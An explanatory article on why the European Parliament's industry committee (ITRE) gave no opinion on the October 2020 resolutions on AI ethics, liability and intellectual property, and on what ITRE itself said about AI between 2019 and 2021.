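# The European Parliament's industry committee (ITRE) and the October 2020 resolutions on artificial intelligence

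## The three resolutions and the committees that gave opinions

On 20 October 2020 the European Parliament adopted three resolutions on artificial intelligence (AI), covering ethics, civil liability (who pays when an AI system causes harm) and intellectual property. Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs (JURI) drafted all three, and several other committees sent JURI formal advice, known as opinions. Each text lists the committees that gave opinions. The Committee on Industry, Research and Energy (ITRE) is not on any of these lists, and the published record contains no ITRE opinion on any of the three resolutions.

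The European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020) lists seven committee opinions on its contents page. Parliament's liability resolution, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), cites two. Its intellectual property resolution cites three. The Dutch version, *Intellectuele-eigendomsrechten bij de ontwikkeling van technologieën op het gebied van artificiële intelligentie* (2020), lists these as the opinions of the internal market, transport and culture committees.

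ITRE's absence is a little surprising given its responsibilities. Parliament is the elected chamber of the European Union (EU), and its members do most of their detailed work in about twenty standing committees. Parliament's Rules of Procedure make ITRE responsible for industrial policy, research, energy, space and information technology. JURI's responsibilities include civil law, intellectual property law and ethical questions about new technologies. All three subjects therefore belonged to JURI, but they were closely related to ITRE's work. The ethics and liability texts both cite the Digital Europe Programme, which funds digital technology, and the EU's joint undertaking for supercomputers.

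The resolutions also followed the White Paper on AI, a consultation document that the European Commission, the EU's executive, published on 19 February 2020 with the subtitle "A European approach to excellence and trust". The "excellence" half dealt with investment, research and small companies, much of which was ITRE's usual business. The "trust" half dealt with possible rules for high-risk AI, meaning systems that could do enough harm to justify stricter rules. All three resolutions refer to the White Paper. In its ethics report, JURI expects the Commission to follow the White Paper with legislation. According to Parliament's summary, *Intellectual property rights for the development of artificial intelligence technologies* (2020), the intellectual property resolution criticises the Commission for not addressing the protection of intellectual property in AI development.

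### How a committee gives an opinion

One committee is responsible for each report and appoints a rapporteur, the member who drafts it. It can ask another committee for an opinion, or another committee can ask to give one. The committee giving the opinion appoints its own rapporteur, who writes a short draft. Its members propose amendments and vote, and the adopted text goes to the responsible committee. For a resolution, the opinion consists of suggested paragraphs. The responsible committee votes on these and prints the opinion with its report, whether or not it accepts any of them.

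Committees can put a lot of work into a short opinion. Parltrack, an independent website that republishes Parliament's records, shows 88 amendments to the culture committee's draft opinion on ethics, dated 15 April 2020. Some covered quite small matters. For example, one amended a paragraph noting that AI raised questions of fair competition in sport, adding that this area needed a regulatory framework. The civil liberties committee was slower. Parltrack dates the amendments to its ethics opinion 15 June 2020 and the finished opinion 23 September. JURI's report followed on 8 October.

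Some of the wording that members proposed at this stage reappears in JURI's texts. The June amendments in the civil liberties committee included a call for "a clear and coherent governance model that allows companies to further develop" AI. JURI's ethics report has the same phrase, with "and innovators" after "companies". The parallel is closer in the intellectual property file. An amendment to the culture committee's draft opinion, which Parltrack dates to 8 April 2020, said that AI technologies should be openly available for education and research, and linked AI in schools to more efficient learning methods. Paragraph 12 of the resolution makes both points in one sentence. Another amendment from the same batch said that current copyright rules still apply where an author uses AI only as a tool. The resolution says the same about intellectual property as a whole.

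These matches do not prove that the wording reached JURI through the opinions. Members could table the same sentence directly in JURI, and the amendments are proposals, some of which their own committees may have rejected. But the responsible committee must vote on the suggestions in another committee's opinion, and JURI had none from ITRE to vote on because ITRE gave no opinion.

Under Rule 57 of the Rules of Procedure, a committee can gain more than a right to advise by becoming an associated committee when part of the subject falls within its own remit. It and the responsible committee then agree a timetable, and their rapporteurs keep each other informed and try to agree on a common text. The responsible committee must accept the associated committee's amendments without a vote on matters that belong exclusively to the associated committee. If the two committees share a matter and the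 responsible committee rejects an amendment, the associated committee can submit it directly to the plenary, the meeting of the full Parliament.

The foreign affairs, internal market, transport and civil liberties committees were associated committees on the ethics report, while employment, environment and culture gave ordinary opinions. The cover of the European Parliament's liability report, published in Slovenian as *Poročilo s priporočili Komisiji o ureditvi civilne odgovornosti za področje umetne inteligence* (2020), lists no associated committees. Other committees therefore had the most formal influence over JURI's text on the ethics report, but ITRE had neither role in it.

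### Why two texts are INL and one is INI

Normally only the Commission can propose EU laws, and Parliament amends and votes on its proposals. However, Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows Parliament to ask the Commission to submit a proposal, if a majority of all its members, and not only of those voting, supports the request.

The ethics and liability resolutions both ask the Commission to propose legislation, so they have the procedure code INL, for legislative initiative. They cite Article 225 and Rule 47, Parliament's own rule for such requests. Both include recommendations on what the law should contain, and JURI drafted the regulations it wanted and attached them.

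The intellectual property resolution has the code INI, for own initiative. It rests on Rule 54 alone and does not cite Article 225. Parliament still uses it to tell the Commission what to do in several places. It proposes, for example, that a future legal framework for AI should be a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, rather than a directive, which each state has to write into its own law. But these are statements of Parliament's view, and the Commission has no treaty duty to answer them.

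The vocabulary is confusing because people call all three reports "own-initiative" reports, since JURI started them itself. Agence Europe's *European Parliament Committee on Legal Affairs adopts draft reports on artificial intelligence* explains that two of them were "legislative".

Under Article 225, if Parliament requests a proposal and the Commission does not submit one, the Commission must explain why. It does not have to propose a law, or to use Parliament's draft if it does. A 2010 agreement between the two institutions requires the Commission to report on its follow-up within three months and, within a year, to make a proposal, put one in its next work programme or explain in detail why it has done neither. In 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, promised to answer such requests with a legislative act.

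The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022, nearly two years after Parliament's resolution requesting legislation on liability. Parliament's legislative file, *AI liability directive*, ends with the Commission's withdrawal of the proposal, which the Official Journal published on 6 October 2025.

### The votes and the advisory committees

*EP's Resolutions on Ethical Framework, Civil Liability and Intellectual Property Rights*, a summary on the website AI-Regulation, dates JURI's intellectual property report to 2 October 2020, its liability report to 5 October and its ethics report to 8 October. Parliament debated liability in plenary on 19 October, the day before the vote.

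The table lists votes as for, against and abstaining. The cover of the ethics report names rapporteurs only for the associated committees, so the table lists none for the last three committees in that row.

| Resolution and procedure | JURI rapporteur | Vote | Committees that gave opinions, with rapporteurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics, 2020/2012(INL) | Ibán García del Blanco (Socialists and Democrats) | 559–44–88 | Foreign affairs (Urmas Paet), internal market (Alexandra Geese), transport (Valter Flego), civil liberties (Assita Kanko), employment, environment, culture |
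| Civil liability, 2020/2014(INL) | Axel Voss (European People's Party) | 626–25–40 | Internal market (Svenja Hahn), transport (Cláudia Monteiro de Aguiar) |
| Intellectual property, 2020/2015(INI) | Stéphane Séjourné (Renew Europe) | 612–66–12 | Internal market (Adam Bielan), transport (Andor Deli), culture (Sabine Verheyen) |

None of the votes was close. Parliament had 705 seats at the time, so the two INL texts needed 353 votes each, and both received over 200 more than that. The ethics text had the most abstentions, but more members voted against the intellectual property text.

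The Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) and the transport committee gave opinions on all three resolutions. IMCO has the most economic remit of the advisory committees, but it covers the single market and consumer protection, while ITRE is responsible for industrial and research policy. The transport committee covers only one group of industries. Parltrack lists 70 amendments to its draft opinion on liability, many of them about automated vehicles.

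### What ITRE's absence proves

The absence shows that ITRE adopted no opinion that JURI printed or that Parliament cited. It is unlikely to be a clerical slip, because separate records agree. Parltrack holds seven opinion documents for ethics, two for liability and three for intellectual property, the same numbers as in the texts themselves, so there is no extra document that could be ITRE's.

It is harder to establish whether ITRE was asked for an opinion. Parltrack's committee tables for the liability and intellectual property files include committees that gave no opinion. The liability table lists civil liberties and the intellectual property table lists constitutional affairs, both without a rapporteur. ITRE appears in neither table. Parltrack's page for the ethics file, on which the most committees gave opinions, has no committee table, so it does not show whether ITRE was asked.

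A blank row may well mean that a committee declined. JURI was working on a fourth AI report at the same time, about international law and military uses. The procedure file for that report, the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence*, shows how Parliament records a refusal. The entry for the constitutional affairs committee reads "The committee decided not to give an opinion". The foreign affairs, internal market, transport and civil liberties committees all gave opinions. The file does not list ITRE as either giving an opinion or declining to.

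ITRE is not listed in the liability and intellectual property files or the fourth report, even where a committee that declined to give an opinion might be expected to appear. This is weak evidence that ITRE never formally entered these procedures. The reason for its absence is unknown. ITRE might have had no interest, no time or no invitation, and the texts do not support any one of these explanations over the others.

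ITRE's members may have influenced the reports even without a committee opinion. Members of Parliament often sit on more than one committee, they can table amendments in JURI, and all of them can vote in plenary. Parltrack lists 1,489 amendments on the ethics file, 588 on liability and 312 on intellectual property, and ITRE members could have written any number of them without the committee taking a position.

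The ethics and liability resolutions both cite Parliament's resolution of 12 February 2019 on a comprehensive European industrial policy for AI and robotics, which ITRE had drafted. These citations show that JURI knew of the 2019 resolution, but not that JURI took anything from it. The intellectual property resolution does not cite the 2019 resolution, though it does refer to the Commission's 2020 industrial strategy.

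## What the resolutions said about industry and innovation

In all three resolutions, Parliament argued that legal certainty would encourage companies to invest in AI. This is the kind of argument ITRE might have made, but it came from JURI's members and the committees that advised JURI, mainly IMCO and the transport committee.

### Ethics: assessment and certificates

JURI's ethics report, the European Parliament's *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020), contains a draft regulation. The regulation sets some principles for all AI, but most of its obligations cover only high-risk systems, which it defines as those with a significant risk of harming people or society in breach of fundamental rights and safety rules.

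An annex lists eight high-risk sectors, including healthcare, transport, energy and finance, and fourteen high-risk uses, including recruitment, lending, medical treatment and automated driving. JURI wanted this list to be "exhaustive and cumulative", so a system would count as high-risk only if both its sector and its use were listed. A hospital's stock-control software, for example, would not count, because stock control is not a listed use. Political campaigns and waste management are listed uses, but neither clearly belongs to a listed sector. The Commission could update the list, so companies could not rely on it staying the same.

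JURI explained the narrow scope in its recitals, the statements of reasons at the start of the report. Recital S calls for a targeted approach, so that the rules do not hold back innovation or unnecessarily burden small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). Recital M calls for an impact assessment before any legislation and a "strictly proportionate approach" for SMEs and start-ups. Paragraph 16 suggests limiting paperwork by using existing tools, such as those in data protection law.

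A supervisory authority in each member state would decide whether a system was high-risk and, if so, check it against requirements on human oversight, safety, bias, environmental impact and other matters. If the system passed, the authority would issue a European certificate of ethical compliance and continue to monitor the system. Developers might have to hand over documentation and, where strictly necessary, source code. Companies with lower-risk systems could apply for a certificate voluntarily. JURI also suggested that public bodies could require the certificate when buying high-risk AI, although those systems would have to pass the assessment anyway.

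The drafting was rough in places. For example, Article 16 makes the certificate depend on an assessment under "Article 7bis", which does not exist in the draft.

IMCO's opinion asked for obligations that increased with the level of risk, with no additional legal obligations in the lowest category. JURI used other parts of the same paragraph almost word for word, but kept only two categories, high-risk systems and everything else. It also used IMCO's text on consumers' right to information, but left out a clause asking for proportionality towards start-ups and SMEs with low-risk systems. JURI may have thought the clause unnecessary, since most of its binding duties would not apply to those systems.

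### The claim of competitive advantage

According to paragraph 5 of the ethics report, rules based on EU values would give the EU "a unique competitive advantage". IMCO had used the same phrase in July 2020, three months before JURI's report. The European Parliament's summary of the adopted resolution repeats the claim. The explanatory statement in JURI's report suggests that the rules might create this advantage by increasing trust in European AI around the world. Neither committee gave evidence that customers would pay for that trust.

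The European Parliamentary Research Service, Parliament's own research department, estimated the benefits of common EU legislation. Evas (2020), in *European framework on ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies*, argued that such legislation could strengthen the internal market. According to a university catalogue entry for the research, *Framework on ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020), an ethical framework could create 3.3 to 4.6 million jobs and add €221–299 billion to the European economy by 2030.

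These numbers warrant some caution because the top of each range is more than a third higher than the bottom. The jobs and output figures are probably not independent evidence either, because both ends of the range imply about €65,000 to €67,000 of output per job. The estimate was also for a law the Commission had not yet proposed, and the cost to companies would depend on its details.

The catalogue dates the study to 28 September 2020, well after IMCO adopted its opinion, so IMCO cannot have based its claim on the published estimate. JURI's report does not list the study among its citations, but the European Parliament (2020) cited it in a footnote to the adopted resolution.

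### Where the ethics report's industry points came from

JURI had no ITRE opinion to use, and took much of its report's material on industrial growth from the transport committee. That committee argued in its opinion that AI in transport could help EU industry recover from the pandemic, create jobs, raise productivity and support regional clusters of companies. JURI made the same points about AI in general in recital F of its report, with transport only as an example. It also copied the committee's request for investment and international competitiveness into paragraph 104, which still covers only transport companies.

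The only numbered paragraph of the ethics report that mentions the Commission's industrial policy is a request for the Commission to make cybersecurity part of that policy. The foreign affairs committee made the same request in its opinion.

Other wording matches amendments from individual members. Parltrack's *143 Amendments of Andrzej HALICKI* includes a proposal to JURI for a proportionate scope that would avoid "unnecessary burdens, especially for SMEs", a phrase that also appears in recital S. Parltrack's *Activities of Axel VOSS* shows an amendment, nearly identical to recital J, under which existing laws would continue to apply to AI with certain adjustments.

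Alexandra Geese, IMCO's rapporteur, proposed that the committee's opinion express "serious concerns" that current law was not fit for purpose, according to Parltrack's *195 Amendments of Alexandra GEESE*. IMCO's final opinion does not include this, but JURI's recital K has a milder version, in which the law "may no longer be fit for purpose".

### Liability: who would pay, and how much

The liability resolution is mainly about operators. In the text Parliament adopted, an operator is a person or company that has some control over the risk of running an AI system and benefits from it, such as a firm that uses delivery drones. A company that continuously defines the technology's features and provides data and support also counts, unless product liability law already covers it.

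The rules would depend on whether the system is high-risk. Operators of high-risk systems would face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if they were not at fault.

| | High-risk systems | Other systems |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of liability | Strict liability | Fault, which the operator has to disprove |
| Operator's defences | Force majeure (an event outside anyone's control) | Force majeure, proper care, or activation without the operator's knowledge despite reasonable precautions |
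| Insurance | Compulsory | No requirement |
| Maximum compensation | €2 million for death or injury; €1 million for property damage or significant immaterial harm that causes economic loss | Set by national law |
| Time limit for injury claims | 30 years | Set by national law |

The liability and ethics reports define "high-risk" differently. The liability text uses the term for autonomous systems that could cause significant harm in a random way, beyond what people can reasonably expect. It contrasts a system that endangers strangers in a public square with surgery in a hospital, where patients have normally consented. A surgical system could therefore be high-risk under the ethics regulation but not under the liability regulation, and its supplier would have to check both lists. The Commission would review the liability list at least every six months but change the critical sectors only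 once a year, to give businesses and research organisations time to plan.

Strict liability was part of the proposal from the beginning. The European Parliament's draft report of 4 May 2020 already had recommendations for a regulation attached. A week later, the EPP Group's *Strict liability rules for high-risk Artificial Intelligence systems* (2020) publicised Voss's proposal, using self-driving cars and delivery drones as examples. IMCO and the transport committee did not finish their opinions until July.

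#### Three claims from one accident

The maximum amounts in Article 5 are totals for everyone harmed by the same operation of the same system. If the claims add up to more than the maximum, the operator reduces each payment by the same proportion.

If a high-risk automated vehicle injured three people in one accident, with claims of €1.5 million, €1 million and €0.5 million, each claim would be below the €2 million cap, but the total would be €3 million. The operator would pay two-thirds of each claim, or €1 million, about €0.67 million and about €0.33 million. The victims could try to recover the remaining €1 million under a contract or product liability law, if either applied. Parliament also encouraged member states to set up temporary compensation funds for exceptional cases where claims far exceeded the caps.

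Article 5 makes several people share one cap, which does not fit very well with Parliament's justification for the low caps. According to Recital 16, the caps can be lower than in product liability law because they cover harm to a single person, while a product defect can affect a whole product line. Article 6 also appears to contain a slip, because it refers non-fatal injuries to the €1 million limit even though Article 5 puts them under the €2 million one.

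#### Insurance and experiments

Parliament worried that compulsory insurance might become too expensive and discourage research. Insurers set prices using past claims, and there were few claims involving AI. Parliament rejected an EU compensation scheme funded with public money. It also did not want to leave the problem entirely to the market, so it asked the Commission to work with insurers on affordable policies.

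Recital L also recommends experiments, pilots and regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised settings where companies can develop and test products under a regulator's guidance. The draft regulation attached to the resolution does not create any.

IMCO's members were more concerned with the older law on defective products. SCL's *European Commission should assess if software should be defined as "products"* (2020) reported that IMCO's draft opinion raised this question about software. In paragraph 8 of the resolution, Parliament asks the Commission to decide whether the law covers digital content and services. It also calls for updates to product liability and product safety law to go "hand in hand", a request also found in an amendment to the IMCO draft shown in Parltrack's *Activities of Marcel KOLAJA*. An amendment in Parltrack's *Activities of Evelyne GEBHARDT* said that AI could benefit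 businesses, "in particular" micro, small and medium enterprises, by improving their performance.

The transport committee's influence on the liability text is harder to see. Parltrack's *Activities of Robert ROOS* lists proposed recitals on the five levels of automated driving and the share of accidents involving human error, but neither is in the resolution. Parliament did compare operators to car owners and refer to compulsory motor insurance as a model, but Voss had been using cars as an example since May.

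### Intellectual property: patents, secrets and authorship

According to the European Parliament's summary, the intellectual property resolution argues that strong protection and legal certainty would encourage investment. It calls for an assessment of how AI affects patents, trademarks, designs, copyright, databases, software and trade secrets.

A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights in return for a public description of the invention. An amendment to JURI's draft, which Parltrack dates to 27 May 2020, pointed out that some AI systems may be too complex to describe fully. A company might therefore struggle to patent such a system. It could keep the technology secret instead, but the amendment noted that trade secret rules have an exception for reverse engineering, which means working out how a product functions by studying it. The company might then be unable to stop a competitor from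 discovering its methods this way.

Parliament distinguished between work that people create with help from AI and work that AI generates by itself. It asked for further clarification on trademark and design protection for AI-generated work, so companies investing in systems that produce such work did not get a clear answer.

The intellectual property resolution says that only people and legal entities such as companies should hold rights. It opposes giving AI legal personality, partly because this might discourage human creators. The liability resolution also sees no need for legal personality, arguing that harm from AI nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with a system, so there is already a person to hold responsible.

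Several of the resolution's business points resemble earlier amendments. Parltrack's *Activities of Stéphane SÉJOURNÉ* shows that the rapporteur proposed a recital linking EU leadership in AI to an effective intellectual property system, and the summary makes the same link. Parltrack's *Activities of David CORMAND* includes an amendment to IMCO's draft opinion calling for equally effective protection for all companies and an analysis of "patent trolls", firms that make money by suing over patents. Parliament later asked for protection against abusive litigation.

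By their own account, trademark owners also had an influence. *IP Rights and AI* (2020), from the international trademark association INTA, announced that the report included provisions INTA had wanted on registering and enforcing rights. INTA had an interest in claiming success, but the resolution does cover both subjects. It says that AI cannot replace case-by-case human review when authorities register rights or decide who has infringed them.

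The summary ends with public investment in infrastructure, digital skills, connectivity and secure 5G networks. This passage is probably the closest any of the three texts comes to ITRE's usual work.

### Small firms and injured people

Small firms had some reason to worry about these rules. A start-up selling diagnostic software to hospitals would probably need an outside assessment, including of its environmental impact. An operator on the liability list would need insurance that might be expensive or hard to find. Under paragraph 21 of the liability resolution, an operator could also face strict liability if its system caused repeated serious incidents before the Commission had assessed it. The Commission could backdate the system's high-risk status to the first incident, so the operator might owe compensation for a risk it had never had to insure.

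Parliament argued that the heaviest duties covered only high-risk systems, and that one set of EU rules would be easier to follow than many national ones. The ethics regulation would also require authorities to give guidance to SMEs and start-ups, and the liability caps would let insurers calculate the most they might have to pay. But the language on proportionality is mostly in the recitals and resolution paragraphs. Neither draft regulation gives small firms an exemption or a lighter procedure, so a small company with a high-risk system would have the same basic duties as a large one.

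Other members thought the approach was too weak. In Parltrack's *19 Amendments of Mick WALLACE*, Wallace argued that ethical AI would inevitably conflict with companies' pursuit of profit, and that an ethical framework was "no substitute" for binding regulation. JURI asked for a binding regulation with supervisory authorities and a right to redress, but Wallace's objection still has some force because the draft sets no fines and leaves member states to take whatever measures are necessary.

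Under the liability rules, victims would not have to prove fault, and operators could not use contracts to remove victims' rights. Under the fault-based rules, an operator would have to pay even if a hacker caused the harm, if the hacker was untraceable or had no money. But the regulation would not compensate someone for discrimination or distress unless it caused a verifiable economic loss, though they could still bring claims under other laws. Recital 5 says that victims need "full compensation", which the three people in the accident above would not get from the operator. A higher cap would help them but would probably also raise insurance premiums for small operators.

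## What ITRE itself said about AI before April 2021

ITRE gave no opinion on the October 2020 resolutions, but it took positions on AI in three other texts. In 2019 it drafted a resolution on industrial policy for AI. In October 2020 it included a few paragraphs on AI in a report on industrial strategy, and in March 2021 it advised IMCO on a resolution about the digital single market. The three rapporteurs all wanted more investment, better access to data and support for small firms. They agreed less on whether the EU needed a general law on AI.

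### The 2019 resolution

The European Parliament adopted the own-initiative resolution *A comprehensive European industrial policy on artificial intelligence and robotics* on 12 February 2019, by 572 votes to 54 with 45 abstentions. ITRE was the responsible committee, and its rapporteur was Ashley Fox, a British member of the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR).

In the European Parliament's plenary debate *Μια ολοκληρωμένη ευρωπαϊκή βιομηχανική πολιτική για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη και τη ρομποτική* (2019), Fox said that Parliament had agreed in April 2018 to write a report, then spent six months arguing over which committee should lead. He called this "a shameful waste of time". ITRE did not begin until October and, as Agence Europe reported, adopted its draft on 14 January. Fox did not name the other committees, but committees were clearly competing over AI well before JURI took on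 the three files of 2020.

Fox wanted a "positive report" that would show that Parliament was willing to adopt AI. He compared the technology to the steam engine, which he said took nearly 200 years to reach its full potential, and told members not to be "a Parliament of Luddites".

The resolution has 193 paragraphs, on topics from farming to deepfakes. It noted that European companies made about a quarter of the world's industrial robots and half of its professional service robots, but that Europe was behind North America and Asia in AI research and patents. Parliament expected most investment in AI to come from private companies. It wanted EU funds and the European Investment Bank to share the risk, and public support to go to strategic sectors where European industry had the best chance of leading. It also asked the Commission to refuse EU funding for weaponised AI and for companies working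 on artificial consciousness.

Parliament thought that companies and public bodies shared far less data than they could, partly because they lacked common standards. It wanted public authorities to make public data a "common good" while protecting privacy, and it wanted market incentives for private companies to share. But it also saw that requiring companies to open their data would give them less reason to invest in collecting it.

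Parliament's demands on skills were fairly conventional. It wanted member states to retrain workers in the industries that automation affected most, companies to pay for retraining their own staff, and schools to teach coding from the early years. It also said that EU researchers left for the United States and China mainly because of low pay, but gave no source.

Parliament called for common standards because the quality of software production was inconsistent, and asked the Commission to work with international standards bodies. It also wanted regulatory sandboxes specifically for AI, so that developers could test systems in real conditions and build in safeguards from the start. It expected this to help products reach the market.

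In paragraph 116, Parliament warned against regulating too early. It said that a comprehensive law on AI "should be approached with caution" because the term covers so many different products, and that rules for individual sectors could be more useful to industry. It also wanted mandatory assessments of how new EU laws would affect the development of AI.

Parliament was much less cautious in other paragraphs. It asked the Commission and member states to consider a European agency for AI and algorithmic decision-making, which would classify algorithms by their potential for harm and investigate suspected violations of rights. In very sensitive areas, the agency would also audit developers' impact assessments and approve or reject the proposed use. A private hospital might therefore have needed the agency's permission to use an algorithm to help decide on treatment.

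An agency like this could enforce sectoral rules, so the two positions do not strictly contradict each other. But prior approval is one of the heaviest forms of regulation, and it fits poorly with Fox's aims. The positions may be mixed because IMCO, JURI and the civil liberties and environment committees all gave ITRE opinions.

Parliament also regretted that the Commission had not proposed new liability rules. Karmenu Vella, replying for the Commission in the debate, said the subject was very complex and promised a report by early summer. Parliament repeated the complaint the following year in JURI's liability resolution.

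### The industrial strategy report

ITRE adopted the European Parliament's *Report on a New Industrial Strategy for Europe* (2020) on 16 October 2020, four days before the plenary voted on JURI's three resolutions. The committee voted 52 to 7 in favour, with 12 abstentions, and the report is dated 22 October. Its rapporteur was Carlo Calenda, an Italian member of the Socialists and Democrats. Most of this own-initiative report concerns recovery from the pandemic and the move to a climate-neutral economy, and only a few of its 102 paragraphs mention AI.

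Some of ITRE's proposals on AI were minor. It suggested vouchers to help SMEs upgrade their equipment and find effective uses for industrial AI. It also listed "humancentric" AI among the technologies that the Commission and member states should invest in, and proposed an expert group that would use AI to predict skills shortages.

The more important paragraph is 36, where ITRE said that Europe needed a legal framework for "AI, robotics and related technologies", covering ethical principles, fundamental rights, safety and liability. It argued that European industry needed a horizontal framework (one set of rules for all sectors) to give companies and citizens legal certainty. ITRE had been much more cautious in 2019.

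The paragraph is also the closest ITRE came to a view on the October 2020 resolutions. It covers the subjects of JURI's ethics and liability reports and uses the same phrase for the technology as the ethics report's title. But ITRE did not comment on JURI's drafts, and supporting a legal framework in general does not mean supporting an ethics certificate or a €2 million cap on compensation.

JURI gave ITRE an opinion on industrial strategy, drafted with Gilles Lebreton as rapporteur and adopted on 10 September 2020, when JURI's own AI reports were nearly finished. In it, JURI asked the Commission "to refrain from excessive regulation" when creating a legal framework for AI, so as not to slow innovation. Axel Voss, the liability rapporteur, voted for the opinion, and Stéphane Séjourné, the intellectual property rapporteur, voted against it. The opinion covered so many subjects that their votes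 may have had nothing to do with AI.

ITRE did not add the warning from the legal affairs committee (JURI) to paragraph 36. Elsewhere in the report, it asked for a "one-in-one-out" rule for all industrial regulation, under which the Commission would look for existing provisions to repeal or revise whenever new ones added costs for companies. On AI specifically, JURI asked for lighter regulation than ITRE did.

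### Nicola Beer's opinion for IMCO

ITRE returned to AI in more detail when IMCO prepared a resolution on the digital single market and the use of AI for European consumers. ITRE's opinion, the European Parliament's *Façonner l’avenir numérique de l’Europe* (2021), is dated 23 March 2021, and its rapporteur was Nicola Beer of the Renew Europe group. ITRE was an associated committee, a stronger role than it had on the October 2020 resolutions. The cover of IMCO's report, the European Parliament's *Izvješće o oblikovanju digitalne budućnosti Europe* (2021), lists six associated committees, including JURI.

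The committee voted on 18 March, five days before the date on the opinion. The minutes, the European Parliament's *Procès-verbal, Réunion du 18 mars 2021* (2021), record 72 votes for the amended draft, none against and four abstentions.

Parltrack's *Activities of Nicola BEER related to 2020/2216(INI)* lists 19 amendments that Beer proposed to her own draft on 21 December 2020, which show her own aims. ITRE changed the draft before adopting it, so the unanimous vote does not mean that members accepted all of her proposals. Parltrack prints deleted and added words together, so where Beer amended an existing paragraph, some of the wording may be text she wanted to remove. The paragraphs she marked as new do not have this problem, and they include most of her proposals on regulation.

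#### Which systems to regulate

Beer's text warned against "overregulating AI" and preferred soft regulation outside high-risk areas. Her new paragraphs set out a procedure:

1. Regulators would apply existing rules wherever possible in areas such as cars, aviation, finance and healthcare, and update them if necessary.
2. They would classify new uses that no existing rules covered by their potential risk, under a clear and transparent framework.
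3. Only high-risk systems would be candidates for new regulation.

An automatic braking system, for example, would stay under vehicle safety law. A program that ranks job applicants might fall outside the existing rules. In that case, regulators would assess its risk and could regulate it if the risk was high. A program that recommends music would probably face no new rules.

JURI's ethics regulation also focused on high-risk systems, but it set some principles for all AI, which Beer's third step would seem to rule out. Her approach naturally appeals to companies that already work under detailed sectoral rules. But how well it works depends largely on whether those rules deal with problems specific to AI, and Beer left that question to later reviews.

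She also wanted sandboxes that would allow research "even in potentially high-risk use cases". This went a little further than the 2019 resolution, which had welcomed sandboxes mainly for testing products and bringing them to market safely.

#### Small firms and economic gains

Beer argued that SMEs needed clear guidelines because new rules cost them more than they cost large companies. She said SMEs "must be relieved twice as much of administrative burden", apparently meaning that the EU should remove twice as much burden as it adds. In October, ITRE had asked the EU to remove as much as it added.

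To support a common European approach, she cited the European Parliamentary Research Service's estimate of the jobs and growth that an ethical framework for AI could bring, giving only the upper figures. That research was about common EU rules on ethics, so it does little to support the argument for regulating only high-risk systems.

#### Money and research

Several of Beer's proposals concerned start-ups that left Europe because they could not find later-stage funding. She wanted better tax treatment for venture capital, full scholarships for top researchers and a special EU start-up zone with less bureaucracy, its own tax regime and regulatory sandboxes. She thought the zone could particularly help economically weaker regions. She also called for a European Disruptive Innovation Agency for early-stage research. She supported centres of excellence that would link AI research centres and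 suggested more flexible networks between universities and industry alongside them.

Her draft set a target of 500 digital "unicorns", start-ups worth over a billion dollars, within ten years. Parltrack's *6 Amendments of Jessica STEGRUD related to 2020/2216(INI)* shows that Stegrud, an ECR member, wanted to replace the target with support for "a significant number" of unicorns. She also proposed that the Commission base all digital legislation on in-depth impact assessments.

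Parltrack's *Activities of Mikuláš PEKSA related to 2020/2216(INI)* records that Peksa, who followed the file for the Greens, asked the Commission to assess the environmental impact of data sharing and its infrastructure. He also pointed to AI's high carbon footprint.

Peksa voted for the final opinion and Stegrud abstained. The other abstainers were Markus Buchheit of the far-right Identity and Democracy group and Manuel Bompard and Cornelia Ernst of the Left. Most conservatives, liberals, socialists and Greens supported the final text, so it was probably a compromise.

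### What Parliament adopted in May 2021

Parliament adopted IMCO's resolution, *Digital future of Europe*, on 20 May 2021, a month after the Commission published its proposal for the AI Act. Parltrack lists the vote as 571 to 17, with 105 abstentions. Nine committees had given opinions, so general demands in the resolution are hard to attribute to any one of them.

The clearest match is with Peksa's wording. Paragraph 6 asks the Commission to support sustainable technology, "including by assessing the environmental impact of data sharing and the infrastructures required", which is his phrase with small changes in grammar. The phrase may have reached IMCO through ITRE's opinion or directly from a member.

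Some of Beer's points reappear too. She had described the pandemic as an opportunity to speed up digitalisation, and paragraph 4 describes it in almost the same words. She had also complained that start-ups were leaving Europe. In paragraph 20, Parliament blamed this on a shortage of venture and seed capital and asked for a European plan to widen the sources of funding, but it set no target for unicorns there. Beer had wanted voluntary data sharing with a particular focus on SMEs and researchers, and in paragraph 24 Parliament supported voluntary sharing that gives SMEs access to other companies' non-personal data.

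Parliament took a milder position on administrative burdens than Beer did. Paragraph 17 says that new AI legislation should not create "unjustified" burdens for SMEs, but it doesn't include a promise to remove twice as much burden as the legislation adds. Parliament also asked for a "fitness check for SMEs" before the Commission proposes laws. Parltrack shows nearly the same request in an amendment to JURI's draft opinion, so it may not have come from ITRE, although it sounds like something ITRE would want.

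The resolution moved furthest from Beer on regulation, and Beer's influence is easier to see in the paragraphs on funding and data. According to Parltrack's summary, Parliament called on the Commission to regulate AI "in a comprehensive way" to prevent unfair or abusive use. It wanted companies to tell consumers when they were dealing with an AI system, and it asked for human control over algorithmic decisions and effective ways to seek redress. High-risk uses would face additional conditions, including transparency obligations.

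### Where ITRE's members agreed and disagreed

ITRE's members broadly agreed that Europe should invest in AI, that SMEs needed help to use it, and that the costs of regulation should be studied in advance. The 2019 resolution asked for such studies for AI, Calenda's report for all new legislation, and Stegrud for digital laws. Energy use was another recurring concern. The 2019 resolution warned that AI could be "very energy intensive", and Calenda's report asked the Commission to measure the environmental impact of digital technology.

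Calenda and Beer disagreed about who should receive the money. Calenda's report set aside recovery funding for large companies with credible plans to become climate-neutral, and he wanted competition rules that would help create "European champions". Beer's text on the digital single market, at least at one stage, called on the Commission to "stop funding big companies" and pick promising firms to grow. Beer had voted against Calenda's report in October, but the record of the vote gives no reason.

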